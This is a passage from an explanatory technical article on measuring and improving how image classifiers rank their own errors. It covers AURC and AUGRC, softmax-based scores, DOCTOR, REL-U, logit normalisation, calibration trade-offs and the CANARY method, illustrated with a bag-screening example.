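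The difference grows with more data. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* that AURC is the error rate with each error multiplied by −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of predictions that score no higher than that error. Under AURC, an error that scores higher than 99.9% of predictions counts ten times as much as one in the middle of the ranking, compared with twice as much under AUGRC.

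To see whether this matters in practice, Traub and colleagues used the existing FD-Shifts benchmark to rank 13 confidence scores on six image datasets. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six. Both rankings were stable across 500 random resamplings of each test set, so chance in the test data is unlikely to explain the difference.

Replacing AURC with AUGRC reversed the order of two confidence scores on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One score came from Deep Gamblers, a training method that gives the classifier an extra output for abstaining, and the other came from running a network repeatedly with random parts switched off. Deep Gamblers had higher accuracy and ranked errors better, but it came eighth under AURC, while the other method came fifth. Under AUGRC, Deep Gamblers came third and the other method seventh.

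### Extra weight for confident errors in security work

For an airport, a measure that gives heavy weight to confident errors seems prudent. If the scanner is nearly certain that a bag with a knife in it is clear, the bag will pass at any threshold the airport can practically use.

Chow's costs give a way to check. If an error costs 1 and a review costs d, the average cost per input is:

generalised risk + d × (1 − coverage)

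Selective risk is generalised risk divided by coverage, so at any one coverage the two rank confidence scores the same way. They can rank scores differently only when averaged over coverages, because dividing by coverage makes an accepted error count ten times as much at 10% coverage as at 100%. That weighting could suit a system that will run at low coverage, such as a door that opens only for the few surest face matches and leaves everyone else to a guard.

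In weapon screening, by contrast, staff who can inspect 10,000 people out of ten million are working at a coverage of 99.9%. They inspect a gun carrier only if the carrier's confidence score is in the lowest 0.1%, so a carrier scored in the top 1% gets in, as does one scored in the middle. AURC's extra weight on high-confidence errors is therefore a fault here, and AUGRC is hardly better, because nearly all the cut-offs it averages over would send staff more people than they can inspect.

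The second row of the last table shows that a scanner can have a better AURC and still let through more errors. With errors at ranks 6 and 8, its AURC is better than with errors at ranks 4 and 10, and its AUGRC is the same. But an airport that can review one bag in ten lets through two errors instead of one. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports a similar experimental result, in which a method that did best at coverages of 50% to 70% had a good area score despite doing worse at 80%. Traub and colleagues suggest averaging AUGRC over only the relevant range of coverages. An operator who knows how many reviews the staff can handle can instead count the silent errors at the corresponding coverage.

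The count should also reflect how serious each error is. For example, one scanner's error at rank 4 could be a knife labelled "clear", as bad as 1,000 reviews, and its error at rank 10 a clear bag labelled "gun", as bad as five. If a second scanner makes the same two errors with their ranks swapped, its AUROC, AURC and AUGRC are the same as the first's, although the first scanner is far more dangerous. *UtilityBench* (2026), which deals with language models whose mistakes differ in severity, proves that every measure computed only from the order of right and wrong answers has this flaw, and that AURC can rate the less useful of two systems as better. Generalised risk can be corrected by adding up the harm from errors instead of counting them. Its average over the ten cut-offs is then about 70 reviews per bag for the first scanner and 10 for the second.

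Ordinary AURC also assumes that the test set has no inputs like the bag with the hand grenade, which belongs to none of the scanner's classes. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) extends AURC to test sets that mix such inputs with ordinary ones. It gives each input two scores, each with its own threshold. At each coverage, the extended measure uses the pair of thresholds with the lowest risk. This makes the result optimistic, because an operator has to fix the thresholds before knowing which pair that is.

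### The gap below a perfect ranking

Excess AURC can also help to explain why a score falls short. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, start from the perfect-ordering curve, which is the accuracy that a classifier would reach at each coverage if its score put every correct prediction above every wrong one. For a classifier with overall accuracy a, the best accuracy at coverage c is:

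1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a

The ten-bag scanner has a = 0.8, so a perfect ranking would make no errors up to 80% coverage. Its accuracy would then fall to 0.89 at 90% coverage and 0.80 at 100%. The scanner's actual ranking includes its first error at 40% coverage, where its accuracy is 0.25 below that of the perfect ranking. The two accuracies are equal at 90%. The average gap over the ten cut-offs is 0.088, which equals the excess AURC.

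Rabanser and Papernot show five sources of this gap:

- Label noise is the average chance, among accepted inputs, that even the best possible classifier would be wrong. Some X-ray images leave it open whether an object is a knife or a metal ruler.
- Limited capacity is how far the actual classifier falls short of the best possible one on those inputs, for instance because the network is too small.
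- Wrong ranking is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs instead of those most likely to be right.
- Sampling error comes from using a finite test set. It shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as many labels.
- The remainder comes mostly from distribution shift, meaning a difference between the training data and the data in use, and from training that stopped short of the best solution.

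Rabanser and Papernot prove that, with high probability, the gap at any coverage is no larger than the sum of the five terms. This bound is weak because label noise and limited capacity, as described here, already add up to the entire error rate among accepted predictions, which the gap can never exceed. The sum therefore counts some losses twice, and an operator cannot use it to conclude that, say, a third of the gap is due to bad ranking. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that the terms interact, which makes it hard to trace a loss to a single cause.

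The experiments are more useful because they vary one cause at a time. Rabanser's thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), used the maximum softmax probability as the score on CIFAR-100 and found an average gap of 0.086 for a small network, 0.033 for ResNet-18 and 0.031 for the larger WideResNet-50. Some of that improvement may not come from better ranking, since a more accurate classifier gets a lower excess AURC even with random scores.

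The ranking tests avoid most of this problem by keeping the type of network the same. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant, cut the small network's average calibration error from 0.142 to 0.008. It left the order of the probabilities almost unchanged, so the gap only fell from 0.086 to 0.085. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks reduced the gap to 0.065, because averaging can move an input up or down the ranking.

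Noise and shift also had large effects. Rabanser and Papernot tested Gemma 3, a language model with four billion parameters, on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The gap was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest. But they sorted the questions by how well people and language models agreed on the answers, so the noisiest quarter probably includes many questions that are clear but hard. To test shift, they added blur, fog and other corruptions to CIFAR-10 images, which raised the gap from 0.004 on clean images to 0.106 at the highest severity.

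### When the answer key is wrong

Every measure in this section is calculated as if the test set's labels were correct. Suppose the bag at rank 4 was clear, as the scanner classified it, and the person who prepared the test set labelled it "knife" by mistake. Then the scanner made only one error, at rank 10, and its ranking was perfect. AUROC should have been 1 instead of 0.69, AUGRC 0.010 instead of 0.080, and AURC 0.010 instead of 0.120.

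Something similar happened in the CIFAR-10 comparison, where Deep Gamblers made 446 errors on the test set but a handful of very confident ones caused much of the harm to its AURC. Traub and colleagues examined the most confident errors of both methods and found images that were ambiguous or mislabeled. This is a further argument against heavy weights at the top of the ranking, since a good classifier's confident prediction may well be right when it differs from the label.

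*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Haolin Guo, 2026) measured how often the images that classifiers find hardest are mislabelled or show several objects. Guo used the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, because people had already checked their labels in two separate projects. The more recent check found that 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. Guo then ran 66 classifiers and kept the 1,892 images that all of them got wrong. Of those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, so a classifier could name an object in the picture and still be marked wrong. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, the kind of image needed for a hard test.

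The older check gives a higher figure, 69%, although the two checks disagree on 14% of all images about whether the label is right. Guo also ranked the images by the average probability that the classifiers gave to the official label. Among the same number of lowest-ranked images, 58% had wrong labels, so the classifiers' worst failures are a fairly good guide to which labels are wrong.

This affects published benchmarks, because builders often make a test harder by keeping the images that existing models get wrong. About half of the images in one such test, ImageNet-Hard, come from ImageNet, and Guo found that for 32% of those, none of the answers the benchmark accepts is correct. The labels in ImageNet-A, for which people selected clear pictures of single objects after the filtering, are much better. One annotator found wrong labels on 10% of a sample of 200 images, no more than in ImageNet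 itself, but could not decide on 60 of the 200.

Label errors do not always change the conclusions. When Guo rescored the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard against only the classes that people had found in each image, the best model's accuracy rose by one percentage point, and the top ten models moved by at most two places. He did not recompute any measures of error detection, which could be more sensitive because a single wrong label near the top of the ranking of predictions can outweigh several further down.

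In security data, a labelling mistake can also make a detector look better than it is. If the labeller and the scanner both miss a knife, the test counts the scanner's confident "clear" as correct. Rechecking only the apparent errors will never find this mistake and can only lower the scanner's error count. A fair audit also has to recheck some of the predictions counted as correct, ideally by opening the bags.

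Comparing confidence scores takes more labels than comparing accuracy. To find the more accurate of two scanners, a tester needs labels only for the bags on which they disagree. AUGRC also depends on the bags on which they agree. If both scanners wrongly call a bag clear, the mistake counts more against the one that ranked that answer higher in confidence. In Kuboyama's tests on pre-trained image classifiers, finding the confidence score with the lowest AUGRC took between 68% and 91% of the 10,000 available labels. Finding any score within 0.0005 of the best still took at least half.

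## Confidence scores computed from the classifier's outputs

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to compute it from numbers the classifier already produces, either its logits or the probabilities that softmax computes from them. Researchers call these methods post-hoc because they change only how confidence is calculated and leave the trained classifier alone. They suit a school or an airport that bought its detector from a vendor and cannot retrain it. The earliest practical use that Cattelan and Silva know of is a 1990 system for reading handwritten postal codes, which used the difference between the two highest outputs as its score.

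### Six scores for three bags

Suppose the bag scanner labels three bags "clear". Bag A is the bag from the first section.

| Bag | Logits (clear, knife, gun) | Probabilities (clear, knife, gun) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0, 2.5, 0.5 | 0.798, 0.178, 0.024 |
| B | 3.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.787, 0.107, 0.107 |
| C | 7.0, 5.75, 0.5 | 0.776, 0.222, 0.001 |

Six common scores put these bags in four different orders:

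| Score | Calculation | A | B | C | Most to least confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | highest probability | 0.798 | 0.787 | 0.776 | A, B, C |
| Softmax margin | highest minus second-highest probability | 0.620 | 0.680 | 0.554 | B, A, C |
| Logit margin | highest minus second-highest logit | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.25 | B, A, C |
| Entropy (lower is more confident) | −Σ pₖ ln pₖ | 0.577 | 0.666 | 0.539 | C, A, B |
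| Sum of squares | Σ pₖ² | 0.669 | 0.642 | 0.652 | A, C, B |
| Maximum logit | highest logit | 4.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | C, A, B |

An officer who could open only one bag would open C under the first three scores and B under the other three. The margins give C the lowest confidence because "knife" is a close second to "clear" there. Entropy gives B the lowest confidence because it measures how widely the probability spreads over all the classes, and both "knife" and "gun" remain possible for B.

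The maximum logit depends on the overall level of the logits, which training does not fix because it uses only the probabilities. For example, adding 3 to every logit of bag B doubles its maximum logit from 3 to 6 but leaves its probabilities unchanged. A shift that is the same for every input preserves the ranking, but one that varies between inputs can change it.

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as the baseline and tested it on images, text and speech. Zhu and colleagues later tested it with three network designs. Its AUROC for detecting errors was between 0.90 and 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and between 0.85 and 0.89 on CIFAR-100. The maximum logit had a lower AUROC for every network on both datasets, by up to 0.07.

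With only two classes, most of these differences disappear. If a detector chooses between "gun" and "no gun", the two probabilities sum to one, so the MSP, both margins, the entropy and the sum of squares all produce the same ranking. A buyer of such a detector therefore gains nothing by switching among these five scores. Only the maximum logit can produce a different ranking.

### DOCTOR

The sum of squares is the basis of a method called DOCTOR. Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021), in *DOCTOR*, started from an ideal detector that knows the true probability e that a prediction is wrong. It rejects the prediction when the odds of an error, e/(1 − e), exceed a limit γ, which is Chow's rule written in odds. Since nobody knows e, DOCTOR substitutes an estimate based on the softmax probabilities. With g standing for the sum of their squares, the rule is:

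reject if (1 − g) / g > γ

The quantity 1 − g is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the softmax probabilities differ. The ratios for the three bags are 0.495, 0.558 and 0.533, so a limit of 0.55 rejects only bag B.

Granese and colleagues also defined a second version, which uses 1 − MSP as the estimate of e. Cattelan and Silva show that this version is equivalent to the ordinary MSP, because comparing those odds with γ is the same as comparing the MSP with 1/(1 + γ). For example, a limit of 0.25 corresponds to an MSP threshold of 0.80. The original paper nevertheless reported different results for the two. Cattelan and Silva suspect that the evaluation used too few thresholds to trace the curves accurately.

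The theory behind the first version is a proof that e lies between 1 − √g − Δ and 1 − g + Δ, where Δ depends on how far the softmax probabilities are from the true ones. If they were exactly right, Δ would be zero and bag A's chance of error would lie between 0.18 and 0.33. But small errors in the probabilities make Δ large. If the true probability of "clear" were about 0.855 instead of 0.80, Δ would be about 0.30, and the range would run from 0 to 0.63. The bound is therefore of little use to an operator when the network's probabilities are even slightly off, and the case for DOCTOR rests on experiments.

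### Learning which confusions matter

None of the six scores changes if the probabilities of "knife" and "gun" swap places. Yet a scanner might often miss knives and hardly ever miss guns, in which case a bag that looks a little like a knife deserves more suspicion. Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, proposed a score called REL-U that learns such patterns from a set of predictions already marked right or wrong:

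uncertainty = Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

Each pair of classes i and j has its own weight dᵢⱼ. REL-U averages the product pᵢpⱼ over the wrong predictions, multiplies the result by a constant λ, and subtracts (1 − λ) times the same average over the correct predictions. It then sets negative results and the weights that pair a class with itself to zero, and rescales all the weights. A pair gets a high weight if the classifier tends to give both classes substantial probability when it is wrong. If every pair of different classes had a weight of 1, the formula would reduce to DOCTOR's 1 − g.

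Suppose the scanner's known errors all involve "clear" and "knife", so only this pair has a weight, which is set to 1. The uncertainties of bags A, B and C are then 0.284, 0.168 and 0.345, and the officer should open C. If the errors all involve "clear" and "gun" instead, the uncertainties are 0.038, 0.168 and 0.002, and the officer should open B. On CIFAR-10, REL-U learned a high weight for the pair "dog" and "cat", which the classifier often confused.

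Dadalto and colleagues compared the scores on 20 combinations of network, dataset and training method. By their count, REL-U was best on 11. For one network trained with the standard method on CIFAR-10, FPR95 was 32.7% with the MSP, 21.5% with DOCTOR and 18.3% with REL-U.

Most of that improvement probably comes from tuning. DOCTOR and REL-U each used a temperature, which rescales the logits, and a small adjustment to the input image, both chosen on held-out data, while the MSP used neither. When Dadalto and colleagues left out both in another experiment on the same type of network and the same dataset, DOCTOR's FPR95 was 31.1% and REL-U's was 32.7%, about the same as the MSP's. Adjusting the input also requires access to the inside of the network, which a customer may not have. Even with tuning, the methods had similar AUROC, which measures performance across all thresholds.

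REL-U also needs examples of errors, and security operators have few of them. Three classes form only three pairs, but 1,000 classes form 499,500, most of which would never occur in a few thousand held-out predictions.

### Accurate classifiers that cannot find their errors

New confidence scores matter more for some classifiers than for others. *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) evaluated how well maximum softmax probability (MSP) ranked the predictions of each of 523 ImageNet classifiers trained by others.

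EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large and accurate model, had the worst AUROC. Its accuracy on accepted predictions did not exceed 95% at any threshold. ViT-B/32-SAM, a less accurate Vision Transformer, exceeded 95% at every coverage below 50%. The best Vision Transformer reached 99% accuracy while accepting 47% of the images. Someone choosing between EfficientNet-V2-XL and ViT-B/32-SAM by accuracy, or even by AURC, would have picked EfficientNet-V2-XL, even though it could not meet an error limit of, say, 3% at any threshold.

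Across the collection, a network's size and accuracy were poor predictors of the quality of its confidence scores. In one family of networks, the larger and more accurate members were better at giving their errors lower confidence than their correct predictions, but they were worse calibrated. In another family, the larger and more accurate members were better calibrated but worse at this ranking.

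Galil and colleagues also compared pairs of networks that differed in a single aspect of training. Knowledge distillation, which trains a network to reproduce the outputs of another network, its teacher, almost always raised AUROC. It had the largest median gain, ahead of adversarial training and pre-training on a larger dataset. It helped even when the teacher was much worse at ranking errors than the student became, which simple copying does not easily explain.

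### Normalising the logits

Cattelan and Silva then tested more than 20 post-hoc methods on 84 ImageNet classifiers to see whether a better formula could fix the bad cases without retraining. One of the classifiers was EfficientNet-V2-XL. With the MSP, its error rate was at least 5% at every coverage, and at low coverages it went up as the threshold rose. The best new score brought the error rate down to 2% at 55.3% coverage without changing the network's predictions. For comparison, with the MSP, ViT-B/32-SAM reached 2% errors at 36.2% coverage and the best Vision Transformer at 61.9%.

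One weakness of the MSP is that it can be higher for an image with two close top logits than for an image with one clear top logit. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes gives one image a top logit of 8 and sets all its other logits to 0. Softmax gives each of the other 999 classes a probability of only 0.00025, but together they take a quarter of the total, so the MSP is 0.75. A second image has logits of 10 and 8.5 for its top two classes and 0 for the other 998. Its MSP is 0.79, so it ranks above the first image.

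The repair has three steps, carried out separately for each image:

1. Subtract the average of the image's logits, m, from every logit.
2. Compute the p-norm of the results, a measure of their overall size: raise the absolute value of each to the power p, add them up, and take the p-th root.
3. Divide the largest result by the p-norm.

In one formula:

score = (z_max − m) / (Σ |zₖ − m|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 5, the first image scores 1.00 and the second 0.93, so their order reverses. After the first step, nearly all of the 1,000 logits are close to zero, and raising them to the fifth power makes their contribution to the sum negligible, so the score compares the top class with its closest competitors. The first step also removes the arbitrary offset that makes the plain maximum logit unreliable. An operator who sees only the full set of probabilities can still use the method, because the logarithms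 of the probabilities equal the logits apart from a constant, which the first step removes.

Tuning means choosing p. Cattelan and Silva tried whole numbers up to 10 on 5,000 labelled images, computed the AURC for each, and kept the value with the best AURC. If no value beat the MSP, they used the MSP. They then measured performance on the other 45,000 images and repeated the procedure for ten random splits.

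To compare classifiers of different accuracy, they divided each one's excess AURC by the excess AURC of random scores, so that 0 means a perfect ranking and 1 means one no better than random. The ten-bag ranking in the last section would get 0.52. Tuning lowered EfficientNet-V2-XL's score from 0.44 to 0.17 and raised its AUROC from 0.77 to 0.87. Of the 84 classifiers, 58 improved noticeably. For the other 26, no method beat the MSP by a meaningful amount. One of them was VGG16, an older network whose AUROC would have fallen from 0.866 to 0.855 without the option of falling back on the MSP. After tuning, a classifier's accuracy almost completely determined its AURC, so there was largely no longer a need to choose between an accurate classifier and one that detects its errors well.

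The method needs little labelled data. For one ImageNet network with 81% accuracy, fewer than 500 labelled images were enough to come close to the best result. Across all 84 classifiers, fixing p at 5 gave nearly the same average gain as tuning it, provided that the MSP was kept for any classifier the method did not improve.

Even 500 images would be less helpful for tuning in weapon screening. At that accuracy, 500 images contain about 96 errors to learn from, but images of 500 ordinary visitors to a school would almost certainly include no missed gun. Tuning on the visitor images would improve the ranking of whatever errors they did contain, such as umbrellas labelled as rifles.

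The method fails completely for a detector with only two classes, because every input gets the same score. After the first step, one logit is as far above zero as the other is below it, which makes the score 2^(−1/p), or 0.87 when p is 5. The method has succeeded on ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and a set of pet photographs, which all have dozens of classes or more.

### Underconfidence and label smoothing

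Cattelan and Silva found that normalisation most helped classifiers that had been underconfident. They had expected it to work by correcting overconfidence, but classifiers whose MSPs were mostly very high already tended to rank their errors well. The researchers suspected that the underconfidence came from training methods that replace each image's label with a softer target.

The most common of these is label smoothing. Ordinary training aims for a probability of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Label smoothing takes a small share ε, such as 0.1, from the correct class's target and spreads it equally over all K classes. It often improves accuracy, so many modern training recipes include it. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, found that it consistently made classifiers worse at rejecting errors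 across a range of large tasks and network designs. They attribute this to how training adjusts the logits, since smoothing pushes the top logit down more when the prediction is likely to be right than when it is likely to be wrong.

The arithmetic is short. In each training step, the push on a logit is proportional to the difference between its target and its current probability. Smoothing lowers the target of the correct class by ε − ε/K and raises the target of every other class by ε/K. If the top class is right with probability q, the average extra downward push on its logit is:

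ε × (q − 1/K)

With ε = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the push is 0.095 for an image with q = 0.95 and 0.050 for one with q = 0.5. Smoothing removes more confidence from images whose predictions are more likely to be correct, which narrows the confidence gap that error detection uses to separate correct predictions from errors. Xia and colleagues found that normalising the logits after training recovers the lost performance.

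### Measuring and correcting calibration

Underconfidence and overconfidence are both failures of calibration. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). A tester sorts predictions into bins by confidence, often 15 bins of equal width, and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The ECE is the average gap, with each bin counted according to how many of the n predictions it holds:

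ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − average confidence_b|

The scanner in the first section, which was right on 90% of bags and always reported a confidence of 0.90, has an ECE of zero, but its scores can't be used to detect errors. Galil and colleagues describe an imaginary model with the opposite properties. It predicts whether a share price will rise, fall or stay level, and it is right only 40% of the time, with a confidence of 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. Its ECE is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.40, which is very poor. But an investor who ignores every prediction with a confidence below 0.5 will never lose money on it, because all the remaining predictions are right.

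Temperature scaling, the correction described in the first section, divides the logits by a constant called the temperature, T:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature T above 1 lowers the top probability, which suits an overconfident network, while a T below 1 raises it. T is usually chosen to minimize the average loss on held-out images, using the same loss function as in training.

### Better calibration, worse detection

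Improving a network's calibration can make its confidence less useful for detecting its own errors. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, tested several popular calibration methods and found that most were useless or harmful for detecting errors. Two of these were label smoothing and mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, mixup reduced the ECE from 4.1% to 3.0%, but it also reduced AUROC from 0.908 to 0.869. Label smoothing reduced AUROC to 0.819. A network trained on ImageNet showed a similar pattern.

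The damage varied by metric and training method. In the same CIFAR-10 test, mixup improved FPR95 slightly, from 45% to 41%, so fewer errors were accepted at that one threshold. In the 2024 follow-up, focal loss, which focuses training on hard examples, cut the ECE on CIFAR-100 from 15.0% to 5.7%, while AUROC fell only from 0.849 to 0.846.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the conflict to the different confidence scores that calibration and error detection require. ECE is lowest when confidence matches accuracy, so that 80% of predictions with a confidence of 0.8 are correct, while error detection is best when correct and wrong predictions don't overlap in confidence. Many calibration methods bring average confidence in line with accuracy by lowering it on all images, including easy ones where high confidence was justified. Mixup and label smoothing improved the overall ECE but made it worse for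 correctly classified images, whose confidences then overlapped more with those of the errors.

The 2024 paper makes this more precise by splitting the loss in a network's probabilities into three parts. Calibration loss is the mismatch between a confidence score and the accuracy of all predictions with that score. Grouping loss comes from giving the same score to inputs whose true chances of being labeled correctly differ. The third part is uncertainty that no classifier could remove. If 100 bags all get a confidence of 0.80, but 50 of the labels are certain to be right and the other 50 each have only a 60% chance, the calibration is perfect because 80 labels will be right on average. But the officer can't use the score to work out which 50 bags to open. A method can lower calibration loss while raising grouping loss.

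Methods designed for OOD inputs caused larger losses. For the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, Zhu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.849 with the MSP and 0.768 with the energy score, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. ODIN, which combines a temperature with a small adjustment to the input, reached only 0.690. A high energy score is meant to indicate that an input resembles ordinary data, but as the first section explained, this helps little in finding mistakes among the known classes. Outlier exposure, which trains the network to give low confidence to OOD images, did less harm, with an AUROC of 0.838. Zhu and colleagues argue that training a network to separate familiar images from OOD ones brings its confidence scores for all familiar images closer together, whether it classifies them correctly or not.

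Dadalto and colleagues object that the earlier paper compared calibration methods but overlooked detection methods. Their own results suggest that mixup hides information about errors more than it destroys it. In their tests on CIFAR-10, mixup raised one network's FPR95 from 32.7% to 54.1% with the MSP, although the results varied widely between runs. With a tuned DOCTOR score, FPR95 rose only from 21.5% to 24.5%. Xia and colleagues' repair of label smoothing suggests the same about that method. Zhu and colleagues also stress that the conflict between calibration and error detection is avoidable, and one of their training methods, based on flat minima, improved both.

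### When temperature changes the ranking

Researchers disagree about whether temperature scaling improves AUROC. Galil and colleagues report that it does so "consistently and greatly". Zhu and colleagues found that it slightly lowered AUROC on CIFAR-10, from 0.908 to 0.892 for the 110-layer network. Even when they chose the temperature using the test labels, AUROC reached only 0.909.

It may seem odd that dividing every logit by the same number can affect the ranking at all. For the three bags, it does:

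| Temperature | MSP of A | MSP of B | MSP of C | Most to least confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.952 | 0.965 | 0.924 | B, A, C |
| 1 | 0.798 | 0.787 | 0.776 | A, B, C |
| 2 | 0.607 | 0.576 | 0.635 | C, A, B |

At a low temperature, the exponential makes all but the top two classes negligible, so the order of inputs by confidence approaches their order by logit margin. At a high temperature, all the classes count, and the order approaches a ranking by how far the top logit is above the average logit. A low temperature also corrects the problem in the 1,000-class example, because at T = 0.5 the 999 unlikely classes together receive only 0.01% of the probability.

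Temperature scaling cannot change the ranking of inputs by logit margin, by maximum logit or, with two classes, by MSP. The two-class MSP depends only on the difference between the two logits, so all three rankings stay the same when every input's logits are divided by the same number. Applying any strictly increasing function to a finished score also preserves its ranking. With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change the MSP ranking because it acts on the separate logits before softmax combines them. Logit normalisation can change the ranking for all three scores, even with two classes, because its divisor differs from one input to the next.

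The conflicting results probably come from different networks needing different temperatures. Cattelan and Silva found that the best temperature for ranking errors on ImageNet was generally between 0 and 1. Calibrating an underconfident network also requires a temperature below 1, so it improves the ranking. The CIFAR networks that Zhu and colleagues tested were overconfident, so calibrating them required a temperature above 1, which worsens the ranking.

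The experiments by Dadalto and colleagues are consistent with this, though they do not report the temperatures they used. Their ImageNet network was badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.41. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.03 and DOCTOR's FPR95 from 76.0% to 55.4%, but REL-U's FPR95 hardly changed, rising from 51.7% to 53.0%. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where the ECE was already between 0.03 and 0.06, scaling changed DOCTOR's FPR95 by at most three points.

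The criterion used to choose the temperature also matters. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, the usual calibration procedure raised AUROC from 0.773 to 0.811, while choosing the temperature with the lowest AURC raised it to 0.861. For VGG16, neither choice changed AUROC by more than 0.001. An operator who needs both a good ranking and accurate probabilities can first choose the score that ranks errors best, then fit an increasing function, which preserves the ranking, to convert each score into the observed rate of correct predictions.

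## Confidence scores from internal features and repeated predictions

The scores in the last section all start from the logits. A network's last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that the earlier layers compute to describe the image. ViT-B/16, a common Vision Transformer, has 768 features. If the bag scanner used this network, its last layer would reduce 768 numbers to three logits, and the MSP would reduce those to a single score.

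Shin and Kim (2026) describe the loss geometrically in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*. For any given image, a small step in feature space changes the MSP along only one direction and leaves it practically unchanged along any of the 767 directions at right angles to that one. Two bags with an MSP of 0.80 can therefore have very different features. One may be a typical clear suitcase, and the other may hold a dense object unlike anything in the training images.

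Most of the information a classifier discards may be irrelevant to its task. For example, the colour of a suitcase's lining doesn't indicate whether the suitcase contains a knife. Examining the network's internal features helps detect errors only if the recovered information differs between correct and wrong predictions.

### Distance to known examples

One idea is to trust a prediction more when the image's features lie close to those of training images. Three scores measure this closeness in different ways:

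- The Trust Score, from *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (2018), divides the distance to the nearest other class by the distance to the predicted class. It first drops a fixed share of each class's training examples, those in the sparsest regions, because they may be outliers. A bag at distance 2 from the "clear" examples and 6 from the knives scores 3. At distances of 5 and 4, a bag labelled "clear" scores 0.8, because it is closer to the knives.
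- The Mahalanobis score treats each class as a cloud of points around its own centre and measures the distance to the nearest centre. It counts a step for more in directions in which training images vary little.
- The nearest-neighbour score is the distance to the k-th closest training example, for a chosen number k. It makes no assumption about the shape of the classes.

The last two scores come from out-of-distribution detection and usually don't depend on which class the network predicted. If a scanner labels a knife "clear", the knife's features may still be close to those of other knives, and both scores will then indicate that the prediction is trustworthy.

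Shin and Kim tested these scores on ImageNet classifiers under 77 conditions. Of these, 75 were artificial corruptions such as noise, blur and fog, in 15 kinds and five severities. The other two were ImageNet-A, photographs that people selected because classifiers get them wrong, and ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions. The average AUROC for three networks was:

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
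|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.8537 | 0.8531 | 0.8318 |
| Trust Score | 0.8262 | 0.8357 | 0.8073 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.4231 | 0.8070 | 0.7756 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.4939 | 0.5251 | 0.6837 |
| CANARY | 0.8545 | 0.8576 | 0.8406 |

A value below 0.5 means that errors tended to lie closer to the training data than correct predictions did. This can also happen without distribution shift. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.46 for a Mahalanobis score on ordinary CIFAR-100 images, compared with 0.87 for the MSP.

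The Trust Score does better because it compares the predicted class with the alternatives, but its performance varies. On ImageNet-A, it scored higher than the MSP for ConvNeXt-B (0.734 vs. 0.698) but lower for ResNet-50 (0.420 vs. 0.554).

### CANARY

Shin and Kim's own method, CANARY, is the last row of the table. It combines a distance with the MSP in four steps:

1. Find the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most, using a standard technique called principal component analysis. Remove the part of the new image's features that lies along them. For ViT-B/16, this leaves a residual of 256 numbers.
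2. Measure the distance from this residual to the 100th closest one among correctly classified training images of the predicted class.
3. Put both signals on the same scale, using correctly classified images held back from training. The distance becomes r, the share of those images that lie further from their own class. The MSP becomes m, the share of them with an MSP no higher than the new image's.
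4. Combine the two with a weight w between 0 and 1:

score = w × ln m + (1 − w) × ln r

Suppose one bag has m = 0.60 and r = 0.05, so its MSP is moderately high but its features are unusual for a clear bag. A second bag has 0.50 for both. With w = 0.95, the first bag scores −0.64 and the second −0.69, so the first ranks higher. With w = 0.70, the first bag's score falls to −1.26 while the second's stays at −0.69, so the second ranks higher. Shin and Kim chose w for each network by maximising AUROC on clean labelled images. The chosen value was 0.95 for ViT-B/16 and 0.70 for EfficientNet-B4, whose MSP ranks errors less well.

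The first step is meant to remove information that the MSP already contains. Training separates the classes along a few main directions, which the last layer uses to compute the logits. One of Shin and Kim's experiments suggests that the distance and the MSP share much of their information. Measuring distance within the predicted class, instead of across the whole training set, raised the AUROC of the distance alone by 0.056. When the distance was combined with the MSP, the same change raised the AUROC by only about 0.002 on average, although on ImageNet-A it still determined whether the distance helped or hurt ViT-B/16.

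However, removing the main directions seems to contribute little. When Shin and Kim varied the share of directions removed from none to 90%, the AUROC of the combined score changed by at most 0.0021. They reason that combining the distance with the MSP makes the overlapping part harmless. If so, the first step mainly saves storage, and the benefit comes from the other three steps.

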